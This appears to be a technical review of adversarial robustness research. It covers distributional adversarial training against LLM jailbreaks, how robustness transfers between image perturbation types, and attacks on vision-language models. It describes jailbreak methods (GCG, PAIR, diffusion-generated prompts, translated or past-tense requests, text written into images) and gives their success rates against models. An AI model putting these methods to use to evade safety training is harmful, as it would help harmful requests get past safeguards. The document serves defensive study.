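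Adversarial training can fail because the local search misses the most harmful noise around a training request, or because the training requests represent natural language poorly. In the second case, a low loss around each training request is weak evidence of a low loss on other requests. Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and LAT handle local search well but neglect coverage of natural language. The models of Xhonneux and colleagues fit this account, since they refused commands but answered polite questions.

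Giving more weight to difficult examples can't make up for requests missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues train against the worst reweighting of their data within a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Any distribution that includes a request from outside the training set has infinite divergence from the training distribution, so their method can give more weight to a rare past-tense example only if the training set already contains one.

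*CHASE* (2026) provides separate evidence that the source of the training prompts matters. It compares two runs of the same training procedure that differed only in where the attack prompts came from. The model trained on prompts from PAIR resisted PAIR but did poorly against several other methods. Its training reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% when the prompts came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

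### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the output is harmful, whatever the prompt looks like. Hu and colleagues therefore consider only the part of the natural distribution in which the answer is harmful, and call it q̃. To sample from q̃, one can draw a harmful answer and then a prompt that would naturally come before it.

Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it has a high probability under q̃. A model-specific prompt, such as one of GCG's strings of odd tokens, has a low probability under q̃ but a high one under the corresponding distribution for a particular model. Since language models learn from much the same text, data-specific prompts should work on many of them, while model-specific prompts should transfer poorly. The researchers tested this by trying attacks created against Llama3-8B on five other models. Natural-sounding prompts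 from their generator transferred much better than GCG strings or random misspellings.

The definition fits translated requests less well than Hu and colleagues suggest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt under q̃ depends on how common the prompt is as well as how often it leads to a harmful answer:

$$\tilde q(x)\;\propto\; q(x)\cdot \Pr(\text{harmful answer}\mid x)$$

Suppose that one prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 of all prompts and gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, while a version in Somali makes up 1 in 100 million and gets one 90% of the time. A defence that weights prompts by how many harmful answers they produce in normal use would give the common prompt about 110 times the weight of the Somali one. An attacker would choose the Somali version because it usually works, however rare it is. Such a defence will therefore tend to neglect some of the requests that attackers find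 most useful.

### Distributional adversarial training

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues generate prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in gradually, in any order. It can therefore keep an answer fixed and fill in a plausible prompt before it.

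Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses these prompts as follows.

1. Take harmful behaviours from the training part of HarmBench, a standard benchmark, each with the opening of a harmful answer.
2. For each behaviour, sample 1,000 prompts from a diffusion model called LLaDA-8B-Base.
3. Try each prompt on the model that needs protection and have a judge model score the response.
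4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in total.
5. Run CAT on these prompts, adding embedding noise to each one.

The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

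where y is a refusal, D_harm is the set of harmful answers, p_diff is the diffusion model and Δ is the set of allowed changes to the embeddings. The expression inside the brackets is the same as in CAT, so the new part is the source of x. The last term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to what it was before training.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using a diffusion model in place of the natural distribution:

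$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, R_diff is the robust risk on prompts from the diffusion model, and M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts for a harmful answer, not the size of a perturbation. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

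Both risks average over the same harmful answers, so they can differ only in the prompts. For any single answer, switching from one distribution of prompts to the other changes the average of a quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over all answers proves the result. With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

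The bound's usefulness depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues did not measure. If ε is close to 1, the bound is close to 2M, which is the most that any two numbers between −M and M can differ anyway. ε can easily be that large for two distributions over long texts. The theorem also assumes that training uses the diffusion model's whole output, whereas DAT keeps only 16 of every 1,000 prompts. Even a small ε would limit only the average risk, and an attacker can still find a prompt that works when that average is low.

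### Results

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They used GCG, PAIR and three other attacks. "Misspellings" makes 1,000 random changes to the letters and word order of each request, and "repeats" sends the unchanged request 1,000 times. "Generated" uses prompts from a diffusion model. A request counts under "any" if at least one of the five attacks succeeds. The last two columns show how often the model complied with requests in XSTest and its accuracy on MMLU. All figures are percentages.

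| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Misspellings | Repeats | Generated | Any | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
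| Generated prompts, no noise | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

When Llama3-8B is trained with CAT, GCG succeeds on only 4% of requests, but generated prompts still succeed on 88%. With LAT, they succeed on 94%. Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful representations inside the model, also fail. DAT reduces the worst-case success rate across all attacks to 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures are 18% and 75%.

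DAT sharply lowers compliance on XSTest, from 66% to 46.4% on Llama, the same score as CAT, and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen, 8 points below CAT. Qwen's accuracy on the easier of two sets of science questions also falls, from 86.2% to 81.6%. Yu and colleagues, however, found that CAT hardly changed Llama-3-8B's XSTest results. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that limit CAT's loss, and this harsher training may explain the difference. They also varied the settings to trade robustness for compliance, and DAT resisted generated prompts better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared.

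The best support for the two-part diagnosis comes from an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. It shows that neither varied prompts nor embedding noise is enough alone. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on generated prompts without embedding noise, other generated prompts succeeded 23% of the time, but random misspellings succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the noise cut the misspelling attack to 0% but raised the rate for generated prompts to 32%.

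More variety in the generated prompts also helped. As the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the generated-prompt attack fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in XSTest compliance. These runs seem to have used somewhat stricter settings than the main experiment, where the attack still succeeded 32% of the time with 16 prompts.

A third ablation compared training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the effective prompts gave 78% robustness against generated prompts, and the ineffective ones gave 39%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts need to be data-specific, but the comparison shows only that training on successful attacks helps. It doesn't show that those attacks have to be typical of natural language, because all the prompts came from the same diffusion model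 and the researchers ranked them by how well they worked on the model being trained.

### Is the norm bound to blame?

The version of CAT in this experiment had no effective norm bound. Hu and colleagues set the radius to ten million, far more than the search could ever use, and limited only the number of search steps, to 20. Generated prompts still got through, so the norm bound can't by itself explain CAT's 88% failure rate, and that rate isn't proof that norm-bounded training fails against changes in wording.

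Even in a larger ball, a limited number of steps may keep the noise fairly close to its starting point, and nothing steers the search towards noise that matches a real sentence. Enlarging the ball alone therefore wouldn't make the search find past-tense questions. This fits the coverage explanation better than the idea that ε was too small, and it is consistent with Fu and Barez's finding that replacing the norm bound made little difference.

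The comparison between CAT and DAT isn't perfectly controlled. On Llama, the two methods used different learning rates, batch sizes and weights on ordinary conversations. On Qwen, DAT used 40 search steps per example and CAT used 20. The gap against generated prompts is probably too large for these differences to explain, but they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

### An attack similar to the training data

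DAT's largest gain is against prompts generated by a diffusion model, the same kind of attack it trains on. Both the training and test prompts use a technique from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), and three researchers worked on both that paper and the DAT paper. DAT trains on prompts from LLaDA-8B-Base, but Hu and colleagues don't say which model produced their 1,024 test prompts. It was probably also LLaDA-8B-Base, the only diffusion model they list, although Lüdke and colleagues mainly used LLaDA-MoE for their attacks. The test requests came from a different benchmark than the training requests.

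We can estimate how much this matters by leaving out the generated prompts. The worst-case rate for the other four attacks lies between the highest of their individual success rates and the sum of all four. On Llama, that range is 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT, so DAT's lead disappears. On Qwen, it is 5% to 8% for DAT, 14% to 34% for CAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. DAT is clearly better than CAT there, and the fall in PAIR's success rate from 14% to 0% is encouraging because PAIR also writes fluent prompts. But there's no sign that DAT beats MixAT on attacks unrelated to DAT's training data.

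Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Lüdke and colleagues broke a MixAT model on 88% of requests with 2,000 generated prompts for each, while PAIR, with about 20 attempts, succeeded on 1%. If each prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time with 2,000 prompts and about 2% of the time with 20. Most generated prompts may therefore fail against these models, even though a persistent attacker usually gets through. The number of attempts isn't the whole explanation, because 2,000 random misspellings of each request broke the same model on only 2% of requests. Natural-sounding prompts exploit a real weakness, and not only in small models. With 100 prompts per request, Lüdke and colleagues also broke GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, on 53% of requests.

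### The missing test

Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as the main examples of the problem, but their experiments don't specifically test either. Some generated prompts may be in the past tense, and PAIR could produce such a rewording, but nobody has reported separate results for past-tense prompts.

DAT seems more likely to help with tense than with translation. Past-tense questions are common in ordinary English, so a diffusion model should sometimes produce them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a modest number of examples can teach a model to refuse harmful ones. When a diffusion model fills in the prompt for an English answer, it will probably write in English and seldom in Somali. Researchers could easily check both cases by translating the 100 test requests, or putting them in the past tense, and running them on Hu and colleagues' released DAT models.

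## Does robustness to one kind of image change carry over to others?

Images allow a cleaner test of whether robustness carries over than text does, because a program can precisely limit how far each pixel moves or how bright each added snowflake is. It's hard to say exactly how much a request changes when it's rephrased as a question about the past. With images, researchers can train a model against one well-defined kind of change and attack it with another.

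Robustness carries over fairly well between pixel changes measured by different norms, but much less to snow, warping or shifts in colour. In the best-known test, training against ℓ∞ attacks raised a classifier's average accuracy under eight unfamiliar attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%. Training against one kind of change can also make a model more vulnerable to others.

### An early test with five kinds of change

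Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained many copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their attacks changed pixels within an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit, altered the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, or warped the picture by moving its pixels slightly. They used six or seven strengths of each kind, for a total of 32 attacks, and tested every model against all of them.

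Like a rotation, a slight warp can take a picture outside a small norm ball. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the warp gives the middle pixel the brightness found a quarter of a pixel to its right, its new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Few people would notice such a shift, but it changes the pixel by 0.1, about three times the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

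Robustness to warping transferred poorly. Training on the three strongest warping settings generally made models more accurate under strong warping, but less accurate under every other kind of attack. Training on ℓ2 attacks worked better. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

Results like these depend on how strong each attack is. A model may seem to resist warping only because the warping was mild. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing mismatched strengths, which made the ℓ1 and warping attacks look more powerful than in the full results. They recommend testing each attack over a wide range, from strengths that barely affect a model trained on them to strengths that defeat such a model or confuse people.

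The strength of an attack matters even when its kind stays the same. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 at one perturbation size lose substantial accuracy at another. The paper proposes a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input, and this network handles errors in the expected strength better.

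### How the ImageNet-UA attacks work

Many of the same researchers later built a much larger test. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wrote 18 new attacks and adapted an existing one. The 2023 version of the paper uses eight of these 19 attacks in a benchmark called ImageNet-UA and leaves the other 11 for tuning defences and for further tests.

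Each attack is a function A that takes a photograph x and a list of adjustable numbers δ, and produces an altered photograph:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), as in ordinary adversarial training, but applies it to δ instead of the pixels. The snow attack, for example, works roughly as follows.

1. Scatter points over an empty grid, and use a filter to turn each point into a snowflake.
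2. Lay the flakes over the photograph.
3. Compute how the classifier's loss would change if each flake were slightly brighter or dimmer.
4. Adjust every flake in the direction that raises the loss, and scale the adjustments back if their ℓ2 size exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat, for 100 rounds in all.

In the snow attack, the perturbation set is still a norm ball, but it limits the brightness of the snowflakes, so pixels can change by far more than in an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. In the warping attack, δ sets how far each part of the image moves, and blurring these displacements keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. In the JPEG attack, δ changes the numbers in the compressed file, which is then decoded into an image.

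Optimisation makes these attacks far more harmful. The eight attacks reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy to 55.2% without optimisation and to 1.6% with it. Random search is much less effective than gradient-based search. In one comparison, 1,000 random attempts per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

People could still recognise most of the altered pictures. In a multiple-choice test, human raters labelled 95.4% of the original photographs correctly and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The glitch attack was the exception, as raters labelled only 80.2% of its images correctly and judged 16% too corrupted or ambiguous to label. Some of a model's errors on that attack may therefore be on images that people can't label either.

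### What UA2 measures

The benchmark's score is called UA2, for Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. It is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under the eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the classifier and ε_A is the strength chosen for attack A. The score has low, medium and high versions, and Kaufmann and colleagues mostly report the medium one. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on any of the eight attacks.

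The next table shows what each attack adjusts and the accuracy, in percent, of five models under it. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 used an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, and the other used an ℓ2 limit of ε = 5. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt, from a newer family of image classifiers, used an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 4/255.

| Attack | What it adjusts | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50, ℓ2 | ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary |
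|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.1 | 87.3 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | Each pixel | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | Numbers in the compressed picture | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | How far parts of the picture move | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Wood | A wood-grain pattern over the picture | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | Colour shifts within horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
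| Kaleidoscope | Colours and edges of overlaid polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | How blocky each area looks | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| Snow | Brightness of each snowflake | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | A noise pattern covering the picture | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| UA2 | – | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 22.3 | 19.2 |

An average like UA2 can be much higher than a model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks. This attacker succeeds on a photograph if any of the attacks works, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure in its column. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.9%, but its accuracy against this attacker is at most 0.3%, the figure for the kaleidoscope attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a UA2 of 19.2%, but its accuracy against this attacker is 0%, the figure for the JPEG attack.

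### What norm-bounded training adds

Both kinds of norm-bounded training made ResNet-50 more robust to attacks it was not trained on, but much less accurate on unaltered photographs. UA2 rose from 1.6% to 10.0% with ℓ∞ training and to 13.9% with ℓ2 training, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.1% to 54.5% and 56.1%, respectively. With ε = 3, ℓ2 training already reached a UA2 of 12.2% and kept 62.8% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The strongest ℓ2 training, with ε = 5, added only 1.7 points of UA2 and lowered that accuracy by another 6.7 points.

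Training only on faint pixel noise improved robustness very unevenly. It added between 12 and 18 percentage points against wood, glitch and carefully placed snow, about 7 against warping, and less than 2 against Gabor and kaleidoscope (coloured polygons).

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, in line with the 2019 results. But the JPEG attack accounts for the whole difference in the table. Under the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained model averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained model 10.4%. The JPEG attack limits changes to the numbers in the compressed image much as an ℓ∞ attack limits changes to pixels, so it is closer to the training attacks than snow or warping is. In another experiment, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 models on a thousand times as many images, generated by a diffusion model. The UA2 scores were almost the same, at 51.2% for ℓ2 and 51.5%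 for ℓ∞.

Adversarial training can make a model look worse in tests where the image changes aren't optimised to fool it. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 43.2% accuracy on the unoptimised versions of the eight attacks, 12 points below the ordinary model, because it was less accurate on unaltered photographs to begin with. The unoptimised attacks reduced its accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary model. A test that uses only random snow or blur could therefore rank a model higher even though an attacker can defeat it almost every time.

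### Ordinary models that do well

Some models without adversarial training also score well. ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every photograph wrong under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255, yet its UA2 of 19.2% is higher than either adversarially trained ResNet-50's. ConvNeXt-V2-large does better than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base on warping, kaleidoscope and Gabor, but much worse on JPEG and snow.

Part of the explanation is general progress in computer vision. The main changes from ConvNeXt to ConvNeXt-V2 were initial training on unlabelled images and a new normalisation layer. At 198 million parameters, the first version scored 10.6% on UA2 and the second 19.1%. Smaller models scored lower in both versions. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised ResNet-50's score to about 6% and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy.

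These results show that a model can do fairly well on UA2 without ℓ∞ robustness, but not that adversarial training is unnecessary. An ordinary first-version ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters, the size of ConvNeXt-base, scored 9.7% on UA2, while the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base scored 22.3%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 83.8% for the ordinary model and 76.1% for the adversarially trained one. The ConvNeXt therefore gained more on UA2 and lost less accuracy on unaltered photographs than ResNet-50 did.

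DINOv2, a large Meta model trained on unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 in the study, at 27.7%. Although it had no adversarial training, it kept 15.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks of size 4/255. But when Kaufmann and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. PGD had evidently missed image changes that fool DINOv2. All eight attacks in UA2 also use PGD, so DINOv2's score may be too high, and the same could be true of other models without adversarial training.

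### Four attempts to improve transfer

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several methods that might extend robustness further than norm-bounded training alone. The simplest combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with other complex pictures, such as fractals. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 4/255, adding PixMix raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone scored only 15% on UA2, though on a smaller network.

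The paper also tests a learned noise generator, which earlier researchers designed to produce useful training perturbations for models that must withstand several norms at once. It reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10, 11.3 points above an ℓ∞-trained model in the same comparison, which scored 39.8%. The paper instead presents the result as a rise from 21.4%, the score of an ℓ2-trained model that did unusually badly. Ordinary norm-bounded training with the extra generated images did just as well as the noise generator.

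Perceptual adversarial training changes the way the attacker's limit works. Instead of measuring the distance between two pictures pixel by pixel, it runs both through an image classifier and compares the hidden states, written φ:

$$\max_{x'}\ L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

This distance is meant to match human perception more closely, so that the perturbation set includes slight warps and colour changes as well as faint noise. The attacker still has a fixed limit, but nobody has to list the kinds of change in advance. Latent adversarial training also uses hidden states, but it adds noise to them directly, while this method searches for an actual image.

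Because perceptual training needs a lot of computation, the researchers tested it on only 100 ImageNet classes. They also tried adding variation regularisation, which penalises large changes in the model's high-level features when the input changes. The table compares these methods with their baselines. UA2 scores from the two datasets aren't comparable, because the images, networks and attack settings differ.

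| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned noise generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255, with generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
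| ImageNet, 100 classes | ℓ2, about 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Perceptual, with regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training has only a small advantage over the best norm-bounded model. The paper's main text describes a rise from 22.6% to 26.2%, but its detailed results list an ℓ2-trained model at 25.0%, which leaves a gain of 1.2 points. Perceptual training was, however, 3.4 points more accurate than that model on unaltered photographs. Adding the regularisation raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 69.4%. *Position* (2024), which argues for systems that can recover from new attacks, notes that in earlier work, too, a stronger penalty improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

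None of these methods came close to closing the gap. They also build on some form of adversarial training rather than replacing it.

### The 2025 study of 23 perturbation types

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers many more models, but its test attacks are less demanding. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters on six small image datasets. They used two training objectives and three fine-tuning methods, which gave 1,440 trained models. The adversarial training always used ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255.

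Twelve of the 23 test perturbations were norm-bounded, produced by AutoAttack's four attacks under each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The other 11 were common corruptions such as snow, blur, pixelation and warping, applied without searching for the most harmful version. The four ℓ∞ attacks had the same limit as in training, so they weren't really new to the models.

A ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million parameters ranked first overall, with an average accuracy of about 66% across the datasets. This average gives equal weight to unaltered images, each of the three norms, and the corruptions. On two of the six datasets, one of them satellite photographs, the best model stayed above 80% accuracy in every condition.

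Models that did well in one condition also tended to do well in the others. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.795, and it was higher for large networks (0.850) than for small ones (0.611). This is encouraging, but a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how much accuracy models keep under an unfamiliar attack. The study also averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so a strong trade-off between two kinds of robustness would have raised the figure as much as strong agreement.

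Pretraining with adversarial examples helped most when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pretrained model ranked only ninth. A broad range of ordinary training data seems to have been at least as useful as adversarial pretraining, which fits the ImageNet-UA results for ordinary pretrained models.

But the 2025 study doesn't show whether its models would withstand snow or warping chosen by an attacker. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 1.6% when an attacker chose them. High accuracy on the 11 corruptions is good evidence that a model can handle bad weather and poor cameras, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand deliberate attacks.

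### Newer results on norms and colour

Robustness to attacks bounded in one norm often helps against attacks bounded in another. *AMRM-Pure*, a recent purification method tuned on ℓ∞ attacks, kept 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks and 65.1% under ℓ1 attacks. Both kinds of attack consist of faint pixel noise, so the results don't show whether the method withstands larger changes that preserve a picture's meaning.

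Colour changes are much harder to defend against. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared nine defences, most of which had trained on the attacks used in the test. PUAT, which had not, trains on adversarial images from a generative model and sets no norm limit on them. On CIFAR-10, it classified 54.3% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks and 25.5% under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 1.2% under ACE, which shifts the colours of the whole picture, and 3.6% under warping.

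Xie and colleagues suggest that this happens because norm-bounded attacks mostly change fine detail, whereas ACE applies the same change across broad areas of the picture. A model can learn to ignore fine noise without learning to ignore a change in overall colour. The researchers also argue that the two kinds of robustness partly conflict.

The contrast doesn't measure transfer cleanly, because the colour attacks had no explicit size limit and may have been stronger than the pixel attacks. Without an undefended model for comparison, we also can't tell whether PUAT's training helped a little against colour changes or not at all. PUAT is only one method, and it was tested on small images.

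Robustness may also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 model already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, trained it for three more epochs on one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy under the others changed. Further norm-bounded training helped against most of the other attacks, but training on snow, wood grain and similar changes usually reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. JPEG training did the most damage. Gabor training was an exception and helped against several other kinds of attack, including norm-bounded ones.

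Over all the pairs, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. However, the starting model had more norm robustness to lose than a fresh one, which could explain part of the difference. Three epochs of training may also be too few. Training on the pixelation attack even made the model worse against pixelation itself, so some of the losses probably reflect unstable training rather than a real conflict between attacks.

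### How much carries over

Dividing a model's gain on unfamiliar attacks by its gain on the attack it trained against gives one measure of transfer. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-50 gained 38.9 percentage points under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 and 8.4 points on UA2, so about 22% of the improvement carried over. ConvNeXt-base gained 12.6 points on UA2 over the ordinary network of the same size. If that network scored about zero under ℓ∞ attacks, as similar ones did, ConvNeXt-base gained about 58 points under those attacks, and about 22% again carried over.

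Between norms, the share is much higher. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 kept 34.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which is 88% of what ℓ∞ training achieved.

The 22% figure depends on the strength Kaufmann and colleagues chose for each attack, and milder snow or stronger warping would change it. On CIFAR-10, where they set the strengths separately, ℓ∞ training raised UA2 from 7.4% to 39.8%, a far larger gain than on ImageNet. The average also obscures differences between attacks, since ResNet-50 gained almost 18 points on wood grain but 0.3 on Gabor noise.

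As *Position* points out, there's little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will resist. Developers have to find out by testing, and they can only test attacks that somebody has already thought of.

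## What happens when the attack uses images and text together?

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can put some or all of an attack into a picture. Adversarial training on small pixel changes helps when someone has subtly altered the picture, but it doesn't address a harmful request written in the picture, or a harmless photograph and a harmless question that become harmful together.

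Researchers have made both image encoders and text encoders more robust, but in the clearest test so far, making one more robust did not make the other more robust. Of four recent defences, only one trained on changes to images and text at the same time, and it altered their embeddings rather than the images and text themselves.

### How a language model reads a picture

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) work mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model.

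1. An image encoder divides the picture, which is 336 pixels wide and high, into 576 square patches and computes an embedding for each.
2. A small projection network converts each embedding into a vector of the same length as a token embedding.
3. These vectors join the embeddings of the typed words in a single sequence.
4. The language model processes the whole sequence and writes an answer.

The image encoder comes from CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore classify a photograph by checking whether its embedding is closer to the embedding of "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a car".

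The language model's attention lets the vectors from the picture affect how the model processes the typed words. Changing the picture can therefore change the model's response to the same typed request. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a case in which altered pictures made an assistant use tools, such as a calendar, that the user had not mentioned in the text.

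Very small pixel changes can be enough, partly because their effects add up across so many pixels. A colour image of this size contains 338,688 numbers, about 110 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

### What a pixel bound covers

A pixel bound covers small changes that move a picture's embedding, whether the attacker wants a wrong description or an embedding that resembles that of harmful content. The bound applies only to changes from some original picture. This makes sense if an attacker tampers with someone else's photograph, but less sense if they upload their own picture, which doesn't have to resemble anything.

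Readable text in an image usually falls outside the bound, since turning a white pixel black changes it by about 64 times a limit of 4/255. Extremely faint lettering could fit within the limit. Training with a larger ε wouldn't solve the problem, because the model already reads the image correctly. Adversarial training usually rewards a correct description or answer, so a model that reads a written request accurately does well in training but may still carry the request out.

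An attack can combine a harmless image with harmless text without altering either. A photograph of a stranger at their front door and the question "What is the address here?" are each harmless, but together they could help someone find a person who doesn't want to be found. A filter that checks images and text separately would have to block many innocent photographs or questions to prevent this. Limiting how much each input can be changed doesn't help either, because neither was changed.

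Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, similarly divide the threats into attacks that corrupt one type of input, attacks that disturb the match between embeddings of different input types, and attacks that become harmful only when the model combines its inputs. The categories overlap, so FigStep, which puts a rephrased harmful request into a picture as text, appears in both the first and the last.

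Jain and colleagues instead classify attacks by the attacker's goal, such as causing errors, bypassing safety training or taking control of an assistant. This classification is useful for judging the damage, but it doesn't show whether a pixel bound applies, because the same small pixel change can serve any of these goals.

### Robust image encoders

One way to protect a vision-language model is to replace its image encoder with a more robust one. FARE, a method from 2024, trains a new encoder g to give an altered picture the same embedding that the original CLIP encoder gave the unaltered one:

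$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)-g(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2$$

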